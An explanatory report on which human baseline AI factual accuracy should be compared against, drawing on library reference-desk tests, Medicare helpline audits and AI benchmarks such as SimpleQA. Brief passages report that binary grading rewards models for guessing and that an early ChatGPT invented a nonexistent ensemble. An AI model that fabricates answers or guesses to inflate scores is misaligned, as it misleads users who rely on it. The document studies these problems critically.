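# What human baseline should AI factual accuracy be compared against?

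## What a human baseline is and how factual accuracy is scored

Developers usually report an AI system's factual accuracy as the percentage of a fixed set of questions it answers correctly. That percentage alone does not show whether the system is good enough to use. Suppose a question-answering service gets 80 of 100 questions right. It falls 20 short of a perfect score, but it misses fewer than half as many questions as a staffed enquiry desk that gets 55 right, roughly the figure librarians know as the "55 percent rule".

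*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, likewise notes that a reader cannot tell what a score of 60% means without a comparison point. The usual comparison point is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention in which researchers treat a problem as solved once the best AI system, working alone, beats the human baseline.

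### The five choices

Anyone who measures a human baseline has to choose who answers, which questions they answer, what tools they may use, how much time they get and how their answers are scored. Changing any of these can change the baseline.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. The word "expert" alone leaves too much room for interpretation. Sample size also matters. In the standard's hypothetical example, 15 specialists with doctorates average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, so an AI system could score 55% or 70% and still fall inside the interval.

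The people and the system also need to answer the same questions. Evaluators sometimes shorten a test for human participants to save money, or grade each specialist only on questions from their own field. The question set itself may also be biased. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI that soon became a standard test. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, which puts models at a disadvantage relative to people. The set is also not a representative sample of what users ask. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

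SimpleQA also shows how tools can affect a comparison. As a quality check, Wei and colleagues had a third human annotator answer 1,000 of the questions afresh, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of those answers correct. The best model in the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% of the full set. The annotator's score is not a fair baseline for the model's, because the annotator worked from sources and cited them, while SimpleQA tests what a model can recall without searching. The set also contained only questions on which two earlier annotators had agreed, which makes a third more likely to score well. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and external tools.

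How long people spend on a question depends partly on how hard they try. The specialists in the STREAM example have eight hours, spend an average of seven and a half minutes on a question, may use the internet but not AI, and earn $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores. A clerk with a queue works under quite different conditions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a test that fails to draw out people's best work gives an artificially low baseline, and they worry that developers would then overstate the danger of a model. In a comparison of factual accuracy, the same flaw would make the AI look more accurate relative to people than it is.

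The scoring rule affects how people and models answer, as well as their scores. Students guess more freely when a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest stating the rule with each question so that a model can adjust its guessing to the stakes. Human participants presumably need the same notice, because people who believe that errors lose marks are in effect taking a different test from a model told to make its best guess.

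### The candidate groups

Six groups could supply the baseline. One is ordinary adults, for which Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of people with at least an upper secondary education. Another is average practitioners, who answer factual questions for a living, such as at a library desk or on a helpline. For them, the baseline would be their everyday accuracy. A third is experts, who have advanced training or long experience in the subject of the questions.

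The best performer is the top scorer in whichever group takes the test. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that beats the median of the human sample from one that reaches its 99th percentile, and they mention the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test. It is difficult to estimate a margin of error for the maximum because a single participant sets it.

The available alternative is the source a user would actually turn to if the AI service did not exist. This might be a practitioner, a search engine, a relative or nobody.

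The last option is to test a person working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to measure how much more a person can achieve with the system than without it. They would still use tests of AI alone for basic screening, and reserve the slower, more expensive tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A question can get a correct answer, an incomplete answer, a wrong answer or a non-answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives an example of each. The example question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is incomplete, or "partially correct" in the paper's wording, because it is accurate but less precise than the question required. "28.0" is wrong.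 A reply that the value is uncertain without a reliable source to check is a non-answer. For a human service, non-answers also include referrals to another office and calls that nobody picks up.

Testers do not all grade replies the same way. Wei and colleagues sort models' replies into three grades, and by their definitions a reply that leaves out part of the answer without contradicting it is "not attempted". But when they checked the human annotator's answers, they counted it as an error when the annotator gave only the year for a question that also asked for the month.

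A hypothetical service receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, 10 incompletely and 10 incorrectly, and gives no substantive answer to the other 20.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over all questions | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Correct over questions answered | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |

All three figures describe the same day's work. The service's managers could truthfully advertise 75% accuracy even though 40% of users left without a correct and complete answer. The figures also depend on how the testers score incomplete answers. If they accept these answers as correct, the 60% becomes 70% and the 75% becomes 87.5%. If they follow the definitions of Wei and colleagues and treat them as not attempted, only 70 questions count as answered, and 86% of those are correct.

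The denominator of "hallucination rate" varies. Jackson and colleagues define the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that did not receive a fully correct answer. The invented service has 10 wrong answers among 40 such questions, so its hallucination rate is 25%, while its wrong-answer rate is 10%.

The rates can also rank real models differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA. Of all the questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%.

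Jackson and colleagues found a similar split among the leading models of late 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, or roughly 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Both finished behind Claude 4.1 Opus, which answered 36% correctly, on an index that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

Most published scores still hide these differences. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks (fixed question sets for scoring models) and found that the vast majority grade each reply as either right or wrong and count a non-answer as wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes the same practice in November 2026. In its own tests, two of the three frontier models guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly. How many non-answers are as bad as one wrong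 answer depends on what the service is for, and anyone choosing a baseline for deployment has to take this into account.

### Errors per answer, per claim and per document

The rates above are calculated per question. Other studies calculate them per claim, or per document, such as a newspaper story. Counting questions or claims gives the same result when each answer contains one claim, such as the year something happened. But a long reply may contain a dozen claims, and one false claim makes the whole reply count as faulty. For the same text, the share of documents with an error is therefore normally higher than the share of claims that are false.

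OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates per claim and per response for the same set of responses. For the model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. So o3 was slightly more accurate per claim but less accurate per response. Length may be part of the reason, since an o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims on average and a GPT-4o response 6.8, which suggests that o3 made more claims per response and had more chances to make an error. For gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the two rates were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

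No fixed multiplier converts between errors per document and errors per claim. The conversion depends on how many claims a document contains, whether the errors cluster in a few documents, and how serious an error must be to count. A figure per newspaper story needs converting before it can be compared with a figure per claim, and the discussion of the newspaper studies covers that conversion.

### Answer keys and their errors

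Every rate so far assumes that the testers know the right answers. People, or increasingly AI systems, write the answer key, which is the set of answers that the testers treat as correct.

SimpleQA's answer key was made with unusual care. One annotator wrote each question and answer with a supporting web page, another answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. The check on 1,000 questions then found 56 apparent errors, which Wei and colleagues reviewed by hand. In 15 cases the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a good answer, and in 13 the annotator had answered incompletely or misread the source. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, so the paper estimates an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road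 or by air. Reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A question about the year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce had two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

Haas and colleagues later removed 145 of the 1,218 SimpleQA questions that had passed their earlier filters. Of these, 101 were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and the other 44 had sources whose numbers were too far from the answer key. That is 12%, four times the original estimate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier filters favoured questions that several models had all got wrong, which can happen when the key is faulty. They also replaced single numbers in the key with acceptable ranges, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. That change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same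 1,073 questions.

Error rates vary widely between answer keys. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which adapts English question sets for Korean speech tests, reports errors in 221 of 4,308 answers, or 5.1%. The rate was 13.4% in Web Questions, where many answers go out of date or allow several wordings, and 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems. Language models checked the answers, so these counts may also contain errors.

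Very hard questions tend to have more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the edge of academic knowledge. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the question or the worked solution, not the answer. The average accuracy of eight models still rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected version, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

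Such errors tend to last. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe answer keys that nobody revises after release and that later benchmarks copy, mistakes included. They searched nearly 21,000 items for cases where stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker ones did. Another AI model weighed the verdicts of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key, so the method may miss mistakes that the models share. Some of the faults came from mechanical labelling rules, some came from older datasets, and others were in items with no single defensible answer.

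Errors in the answer key limit everyone's score. If 3 answers in 100 are wrong, a person who knows every fact will score about 97%, and a gap of a point or two near the top may come from errors in the key. These errors may also affect people and models differently. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Where Wikipedia is wrong, a model that learned the error from the article is marked correct, while a librarian who checks the original record is marked wrong.

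## Secret tests of library reference desks

Since around 1970, researchers have had people pose as ordinary library users, in person or by telephone, and ask questions whose answers the researchers already knew. These unobtrusive tests give a baseline for average practitioners.

### How the tests work

Terence Crowley and Thomas Childers set the pattern for secret tests of reference desks with *Information Service in Public Libraries* (1971). Libraries had previously relied on surveys of user satisfaction. Whitlatch explains in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (1989) that users tended to report high satisfaction and that the surveys gave librarians little they could use to improve.

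In an unobtrusive test, the testers write questions with short, documented answers and check that the library has a source for each. They then train proxies, often students, to pose as users. Each proxy asks the assigned questions at the desk or by telephone and writes down the replies, which the testers mark against their answer key. Staff do not know which users are proxies, so they cannot make a special effort for the test.

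The proxies follow rules that keep the encounters comparable. In studies by the American library researchers Peter Hernon and Charles McClure, if staff only pointed a proxy to a book, the proxy would pretend to look through it and then go back to the same person for help. Proxies did not suggest sources or push for a referral to someone else. Childers remarked in 1987 that researchers were still using the method much as he and Crowley had, and that they had started the tradition unintentionally.

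### The 55 percent rule

Hernon and McClure published the best-known of these studies in *Library Journal* in 1986. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reviews its design and results. Hernon and McClure tested 26 libraries in the western, southern and midwestern United States, one public and one academic in each city. All of the libraries belonged to a federal programme that supplies them with government publications, which contained the answers to all 15 test questions. In each library, library-science students posing as users asked general reference librarians seven of the questions and specialists in government documents the other eight, for a total of 390 questions over four months.

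Staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. The specialists got 65% right and the general librarians 59%. That gap is weak evidence that the specialists were more accurate, because the two groups faced different questions and a six-point difference on about 200 questions each could easily be due to chance.

Whitlatch breaks down the 149 failures by cause. Staff supplied wrong data in 96 cases, replied "don't know" without a referral in 30, and wrongly said that the library did not own a source with the answer in 23. The last two outcomes are non-answers because they left the user with nothing. The wrong-answer rate was therefore about 25% and the non-answer rate about 14%. Of the 337 questions that staff did answer, they got 72% right, compared with 62% of all the questions asked.

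Staff spent an average of three to five minutes on a question, whatever its subject, and gave two-thirds of their correct answers within three minutes. They offered a referral in only 17% of interactions. Whitlatch, who criticised the method in other respects, thought these studies showed that many librarians overrated their expertise on factual questions. She advised them to send users to an expert source rather than give an answer of uncertain quality.

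Hernon and McClure derived the 55% figure by combining the result of the 1986 study with earlier unobtrusive tests, their own and other people's, in which accuracy ranged from 50% to 62%. They proposed a second rule, that librarians spend no more than five minutes on most factual questions. They also asked whether libraries should keep funding reference desks so generously if trained professionals could not do better. Patricia Hults, another writer on reference work, recalled that librarians responded "first with shock, then with denial".

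### The Illinois and Maryland studies

The staff of Illinois State University's Milner Library wanted to know whether such figures applied to them. *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library* (Elzy, Nourie and colleagues, 1991) describes how 20 undergraduates put ten questions to each of 19 librarians in April 1989, for a total of 190 exchanges. The researchers began with hundreds of candidate questions, checked about 150 against the library's collection and used 58. Some were factual, such as who was secretary of state when a certain diplomat was his assistant, and others were requests for material, such as articles on the short story "The Lottery". The librarians knew that a test would take place that year but not when.

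In 58 incidents, or 31%, the librarian gave the student a complete and correct answer. In another 53, the librarian led or directed the student to a source or person that provided one. Academic librarians often consider this the proper service, since they are also supposed to teach students how to find things. Counting these incidents as successes raises the rate to 58%. Also counting partial answers and sensible referrals to the catalogue or another floor raises it to 67%.

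Only 10 replies, or 5%, were outright wrong. In 26 more incidents the librarian sent the student to an unsuitable source or person, and in 18 the librarian found nothing. Scores ran from 15 points for a complete answer to 0 for a wrong one, with 5 for finding no answer. Elzy and colleagues admitted that a wrong answer deserved a negative score, and said they used zero only to simplify data processing.

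The librarians' average scores ranged from 7.1 to 13.9, but each average came from about ten questions, and the questions differed between subjects. Spending longer with a student did not make the answer noticeably more accurate. Friendlier librarians were only slightly more accurate.

Maryland's state library division ran a much larger test in 1983. Proxies asked the same 40 "moderately difficult" questions at 60 branches in 22 public library systems, half in person and half by telephone (Dyson, *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*, 1999). Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published the results in 1985, and Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* reprints their outcome table. Of 2,400 questions, staff answered 54.9% correctly, 3.5% partially and 5.7% incorrectly. For the other 36%, they named a source, directed the proxy elsewhere inside or outside the library, or offered nothing.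 When staff gave an answer, it was fully correct 86% of the time.

Dudak argues that the 55% figure is a myth created by strict scoring. In her recount, she also credits staff who named a source containing the answer, gave directions that led to it, or referred the user to another organisation, and she gets 80.7% correct. This seems too generous. The table does not record whether the outside referrals, 7.3% of all questions, produced an answer. Pointing someone to a source is also less useful than answering. Elzy and colleagues cite research by Charles Bunge in which library users got correct answers 47% of the time when a busy librarian merely directed them to appropriate sources, compared with 65% when a librarian with time to spare helped them search.

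Dudak is right, though, that most of Maryland's failures were not false answers. Beth Paskoff's telephone test of 51 academic health and hospital libraries found the same pattern. According to Agosto and Anderton's *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (2007), staff in her study answered 63.4% of questions correctly and 3.6% incorrectly, referred 25.2% elsewhere and left 7.8% unanswered. The table below counts only answers that staff gave directly in the Maryland and Illinois studies, and the Illinois remainder includes eight incidents that the researchers could not score.

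| Study | Correct | Wrong | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernon and McClure | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Maryland, 1983 | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| Illinois State, 1989 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| Paskoff | 63% | 4% | 33% |

Hernon and McClure's wrong-answer rate is four to seven times as high as the others, and part of the difference may come from their method. They assigned every question that staff did not get right to one of three causes of failure, so the wrong data category may include partial answers. Their proxies also went back for more help after staff pointed them to a source, which may have turned some directions into right or wrong answers.

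For a comparison with AI, the share of wrong answers matters as much as the share of correct ones. A chatbot that answered 55% of Maryland's questions correctly and the other 45% incorrectly would match the library desks by the 55 percent rule, but it would give about eight times as many wrong answers as the desks did.

### Training in Maryland

The Maryland surveys also found that correct answers were associated with the behaviour of the individual librarian, but not with the size of the collection, the number of staff, how busy they were or how long they spent on a question. According to Hults, the strongest predictors included how well the librarian found out what the user wanted and whether they checked afterwards that the answer had met the need.

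The state then designed a three-day workshop on these behaviours and trained more than 200 staff from 14 library systems. Participants practised on real users' questions and later coached each other at work. When the state surveyed the same 60 branches again, trained librarians answered more than 77% of the questions correctly, while untrained librarians answered 60% correctly.

Dyson attributes the difference to the training. This is plausible, but she worked for the department that ran the training, and her account doesn't mention assigning libraries to the workshop at random, so more motivated systems may have sent more people. The improvement did continue. In the fourth survey, in 1994, the lowest-scoring library system did better than the highest-scoring system did in 1983. A human baseline can therefore change a good deal in about a decade, even when the people have the same job and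 similar tools.

### Whether test questions resemble real ones

Whitlatch mainly objects that unobtrusive tests cover a small part of reference work. She surveyed five academic libraries in northern California, where librarians and users filled in matching questionnaires about 257 real encounters. Only 11.3% of the requests were for a specific fact, 18.0% concerned a particular publication, and the other 70.7% were for material on a subject or help using the library. Childers had guessed that the tests represented about one-eighth of the questions people ask.

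She also disputed that the test questions were easy. Hernon and McClure considered factual questions among the simpler kinds, but librarians in her survey rated them as less routine than other requests. Such questions involved subjects the librarians knew less well and sources they seldom used. They are also uncommon, so librarians get little practice at answering them.

Proxies may lower the score further because they behave differently from real users. Real users can tell the librarian when an answer misses the point, and in Whitlatch's survey, those who did were more likely to find what they needed. Proxies don't need the answer themselves and follow instructions not to steer the search. Real users also do some of the searching, since librarians gave a direct answer to only about a third of factual questions and otherwise helped users look for themselves.

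Hernon and McClure replied that they had never claimed to measure all of reference service. Their method tests responses to factual and bibliographic questions, and librarians and researchers had judged their questions typical of those that desks receive. They also pointed out that other methods had produced similar results. For example, Charles Bunge and Marjorie Murfin surveyed real users in 31 libraries and counted a question as a success only if the user said they had found exactly what they wanted and were completely satisfied. The success rate was 55.8% for all questions and 46.7% for factual ones.

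This reply is good enough here because a comparison of factual accuracy mainly needs data on factual requests. Judging whether a library desk is worth its budget would also require data on the other 70% of requests. The agreement with Bunge and Murfin is weaker support than it looks, however, because their survey measured whether users felt they had succeeded, and users may feel that way even after receiving a false answer.

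User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy because people who ask a question usually do not know the answer. In Jardine's survey, *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* (1995), 99 of 100 users of a university library in Albany said they would return to the same librarian. Of the six who did not say that their question had been answered satisfactorily, five were still very satisfied with the person who had helped them. The librarians knew about the survey, which may have improved their manner.

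### How question difficulty sets the score

Andrew Hubbertz made a more damaging criticism in 2005, arguing that the steady results of 50% to 60% came largely from the questions the testers chose. Testers commonly discard questions that nearly every library gets right or nearly every library gets wrong. This makes sense for ranking libraries, because those questions do not separate the good from the bad. But the remaining questions will tend to produce an average in the middle, however good the libraries are. SimpleQA has a similar distortion because it kept only questions that a model had answered incorrectly at least once.

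Studies with unusually easy or hard questions support him. Agosto and Anderton called the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five questions that library students said they had once asked by telephone. The questions included the date of Valentine's Day, the population of Montana and the French word for "chiropractor". Staff answered 117 of 125 correctly, or 93.6%, and gave seven wrong answers. The French word was the hardest, with 20 correct answers out of 25. In 86 of the calls, staff named no source, so the caller could not check the answer.

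A study of rural libraries, which also used fairly easy questions, found 81% accuracy. At the low end, Juris Dilevko and Elizabeth Dolan asked 21 Canadian public libraries about topics then in the news, such as whether it was legal to sell a particular petrol additive. Library staff got 34.2% right, even with credit for referrals that led to a correct answer.

| Questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Current affairs, Canadian public libraries (Dilevko and Dolan) | 34.2% |
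| "Moderately difficult", Maryland public libraries (Gers and Seward) | 54.9% |
| Government documents, US depository libraries (Hernon and McClure) | 62% |
| Simple facts, rural public libraries (Partin) | 81% |
| Simple facts, large public libraries (Agosto and Anderton) | 93.6% |

Difficulty is the most obvious explanation for the range of nearly 60 points, though it may not account for all of it, because the libraries, years and scoring rules also differ. Tewell adds that government documents need more expertise than standard reference questions, and that accuracy would rise sharply if testers included the routine enquiries that fill much of a librarian's day. If half of a desk's questions were as easy as Agosto and Anderton's and half were as hard as Maryland's, the desk would get 74% right at the accuracy measured in those two studies.

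Librarians may be even more accurate in real practice. John Richardson, who worked with Matthew Saxton on a large study of reference encounters, reported much higher accuracy in "Reference Is Better Than We Thought" (2002).

Hubbertz thought the tests were better suited to ranking libraries than to judging the quality of a service, provided that every library gets the same questions. On that view, the comparison between trained and untrained staff in Maryland is reasonably sound. But the national figure of 55% has no fixed meaning, so we can't compare it with a model's score on SimpleQA or any other question set.

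### Chat reference

When libraries began answering questions by online chat, they also began keeping transcripts, which let researchers grade answers to real questions without sending in proxies. In *Not Dead Yet!*, Radford and Connaway (2013) examined 850 chat sessions from 2004 to 2006 and 560 chat and instant-messaging sessions from 2010, all from an international library service. About 27% of the queries in the first set and 31% in the second were ready reference, meaning simple factual questions. The share of these that received a correct and complete answer with a citation rose from 78% to 90%.

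Those percentages probably overstate the service's accuracy a little. They correspond to 141 and 151 good answers, but the two sets contained 243 and 179 ready-reference queries, so the researchers evidently left some queries out of the accuracy count. The good answers make up 58% and 84% of all the ready-reference queries. The researchers may have had good reasons to omit some, such as a user disconnecting. By either measure, accuracy improved, and by 2010 it was well above 55%. The questions were ones users had chosen themselves, and a good answer also had to include a citation.

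Librarians should be more accurate over chat than at the desk, because they can search the web while typing, copy the answer from the source and include a link. Chat is also the more natural comparison for an AI chatbot, because in both cases the user types a question and gets a typed reply.

### AI systems on library questions

Several studies have put library questions to AI systems, but none of those described here scored librarians and AI systems on the same questions by the same rules. Two of the newest measure fairness, meaning whether a model replies differently to different people, and do not measure whether its replies are correct. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) instructed open models to act as librarians at named institutions and varied the apparent identity of the user. Its public-library questions concerned tasks such as printing a document or recovering access to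 an email account. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) did much the same with six models and invented university users. An earlier study tested the fairness of human librarians in a similar way, with emails from fictitious users whose names suggested different ethnic backgrounds.

In 2025, Sharon Whitfield and Sharon Yang graded the accuracy of ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini and Copilot on 28 questions that users had sent to the chat service of Rider University's library between July 2023 and May 2024. They rated each reply from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Gemini had the highest total score, with 592 of a possible 1,120 points, and Copilot had the lowest, with 433. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Shen (2026) reviews the study in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in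 Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*.

Gemini's total, 53% of the maximum, is not comparable to the 55 percent rule, because half of the possible points were for friendliness and instructiveness. Shen also notes that both raters were reference librarians at Rider and might not have been impartial. They knew which chatbot had written each reply. Yang and Whitfield's *A Comparative Analysis of AI Tools for Research Support* describes scores for the four AI tools but none for the library's own staff.

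A medical study comes closer to comparing AI with librarians. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-4 tool questions from clinicians that medical librarians had already answered. In 83.3% of cases, the tool's reply included every element that the evaluators considered most important in the librarians' summary. But because the librarians' summaries were the answer key, the librarians would score 100% by design, and correcting a librarian's mistake could only have counted against the tool.

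In August 2025 the *Washington Post* asked three professional librarians to help evaluate AI research tools on a set of tough questions, according to Jordan News' *5 Tips for Getting Better Answers from Artificial Intelligence*. Google's AI Mode, which combines a search engine with a chatbot, came first among nine tools, and ChatGPT came second, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?* The ranking compares the tools only with each other, so it doesn't show how many of the questions a reference desk would have answered.

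An older study, *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?*, partly supplies the missing comparison. It tested the free ChatGPT of February 2023, which could not search the web or the library's catalogue, on 58 questions emailed to the music library of McGill University in Montreal. The model did poorly on accuracy. One user wanted to identify a recording of a Mozart quintet that a friend had heard on the radio, supposedly by the "Menuhin Ensemble" and with some connection to McGill. ChatGPT invented a student ensemble of that name at the university. A library staff member realised that the friend had probably heard the clarinettist Anthony McGill, and sent a link to a performance.

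That is one example, chosen by a librarian, and the model is long out of date. The study scored only ChatGPT's replies, even though the library had its own staff's answers to compare. Rider's chat log presumably held the librarians' replies too. To get a proper human baseline, the researchers could have removed the names from both sets of answers, mixed them and asked outside experts to grade them.

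## Test calls to government helplines and benefits counsellors

Helpline staff have a narrower job than reference librarians. They answer questions about one programme, usually from official scripts or web pages, and callers rely on the answers when they choose an insurance plan or fill in a tax return. Auditors and researchers have tested these services unobtrusively, much as library desks have been tested. Many of the tests concern Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested several Medicare helplines in the early 2000s.

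### Billing questions from doctors

Doctors' offices can call Medicare's contractors to ask how to bill for a treatment. GAO published a first test of these lines in 2002. It covered 61 calls to five call centres, and 85% of the answers were incorrect or incomplete.

A larger test followed in GAO's *Call Centers Need to Improve Responses to Policy-Oriented Questions from Providers* (2004). The auditors collected 18 frequently asked questions from the contractors' own websites and dropped three that officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, considered problematic. They asked four of the remaining questions 75 times each, across 34 call centres. Of the 300 answers, 12 (4%) were correct and complete, 125 (42%) were partially correct or incomplete, and 163 (54%) were incorrect. Each question received between one and five correct and complete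 answers out of 75.

The 4% partly reflects a strict scoring standard. A complete answer had to explain the billing rule and also give the right billing codes or name a document that contained them. This standard does not explain the 54%, because the auditors marked an answer incorrect only if it contained false information that could lead a doctor to bill wrongly or not to claim at all.

The reference material caused much of the trouble. When the auditors asked how to bill for treatment by therapy students, staff mentioned 13 sources. Twelve were wrong or lacked part of the answer. The other contained the auditors' exact question, but it answered the question incompletely and put the missing parts elsewhere in the document, so a conscientious employee could have read that answer aloud and still failed the test.

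The test questions were also unusually hard. Most calls were about the status of a claim or whether a patient was eligible, which staff could look up. CMS officials estimated that policy questions made up about 500,000 of the roughly 10 million calls staff answered in the 2003 fiscal year, so the result applies to about one call in twenty. According to GAO, CMS responded by having the call centres pass complex questions to research specialists from January 2005. The specialists had more time and usually replied in writing.

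### The public Medicare line

Staff on 1-800-MEDICARE, the helpline for the public, did much better. For GAO's *Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved* (2004), auditors made 420 calls in July 2004 and asked each of six questions 70 times. Staff answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the other 10% ended without an answer. Most of those had either been cut off or gone to a contractor's office that was closed.

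The auditors drew the questions from the topics that staff looked up most often, so the test is less open to Whitlatch's objection to library tests, that the questions were unlike those people usually ask. CMS confirmed the answers beforehand. GAO found that accuracy varied widely from question to question.

| Question | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone with a private top-up policy get a drug discount card? | 81% | 16% | 3% |
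| Which discount card is cheapest for these drugs? | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Does Medicare pay for an eye exam and new glasses? | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| Does Medicare pay for a power wheelchair? | 64% | 14% | 21% |
| Should a husband join Part B while his wife's employer insures him? | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Does this income qualify for a $600 drug credit? | 20% | 79% | 1% |

People pay a monthly premium for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services. Without the $600 question, staff would have answered 69% of calls accurately instead of 61%. With only six questions, the choice of one can change the average as much as a year of training.

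Staff needed no knowledge of Medicare to be hired. They had about two weeks of classroom training and searched more than 670 scripts for the answer during each call. Staff scored highest on the question about top-up policies, which a single script clearly answered. The $600 question required two scripts because some kinds of income did not count towards the limit, but most staff added up all the income. Some staff misunderstood the scripts. A script on power wheelchairs required patients to have adequate "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, but one employee told the caller that Medicare required enough trunk space in the car.

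CMS objected that GAO had marked incomplete answers as inaccurate. GAO replied that this could have happened on only two of the six questions, those on wheelchairs and Part B. It also argued that an answer about wheelchairs would mislead callers if it left out the patient's share of the cost, which was at least $1,000. That seems right for a question about whether Medicare will pay.

The auditors' treatment of refusals is harder to defend. In 20 of the Part B calls, staff said that enrolment was a personal decision and that they could not answer. The auditors counted these calls as inaccurate, but they are non-answers. Reclassifying them lowers the inaccurate share from 29% to 24% for all 420 calls, and from 41% to about 13% for the Part B question.

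The auditors tested the line again in 2006, with 500 calls and five questions, and counted inappropriate replies as a separate category. GAO reported that staff answered about two-thirds of the calls accurately and completely. Another 18% of calls received inaccurate answers, 8% received inappropriate ones, 3% received incomplete ones, and 5% went unanswered. Staff were right 90% of the time about who could get extra financial help, but only 41% of the time about which drug plan would cost a caller's relative the least. On the drug plan question, GAO noted, staff told 35% of callers that they needed the relative's private details, although staff already had the information they needed.

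### Drug-plan call centres

In 2006 Medicare began offering prescription drug coverage through private insurers, and each insurer had to run a telephone line. GAO's *Prescription Drug Plan Sponsor Call Center Responses Were Prompt* (2006) covers 900 calls to ten of the largest insurers and gives the results for each question. The auditors reached staff in 864 calls and received an accurate and complete answer in 294 of these, or 34%. Staff gave incomplete answers in 29% of these calls and inaccurate answers in 22%, and in the other 15% they said they did not know or could not answer.

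| Question | Complete | Incomplete | Inaccurate | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan for someone on three drugs, and its yearly cost | 29% | 37% | 26% | 8% |
| Cheapest plan for someone on eight drugs, and its yearly cost | 14% | 31% | 25% | 30% |
| Is there a plan with no premium for a low-income person? | 34% | not possible | 31% | 35% |
| What can someone do if the plan does not cover a drug? | 32% | 50% | 15% | 2% |
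| What do restrictions on a covered drug mean? | 60% | 24% | 14% | 2% |

An answer on costs counted as complete only if staff named the right plan and gave its yearly cost to within 5%. In the eight-drug calls, 23 employees named the right plan but gave the wrong cost, and 11 of them understated it by more than $1,000.

The auditors called each centre 18 times with each question, rather than once as in the Maryland library survey, so they could also see how much answers varied within a centre. At all ten centres, some staff answered the question about low-income callers correctly, some answered it wrongly and some could not answer, so a caller who rang twice could easily get two different answers. The auditors found 98% of the staff polite, professional and easy to understand, so manner was as poor a guide to accuracy here as at the library desks.

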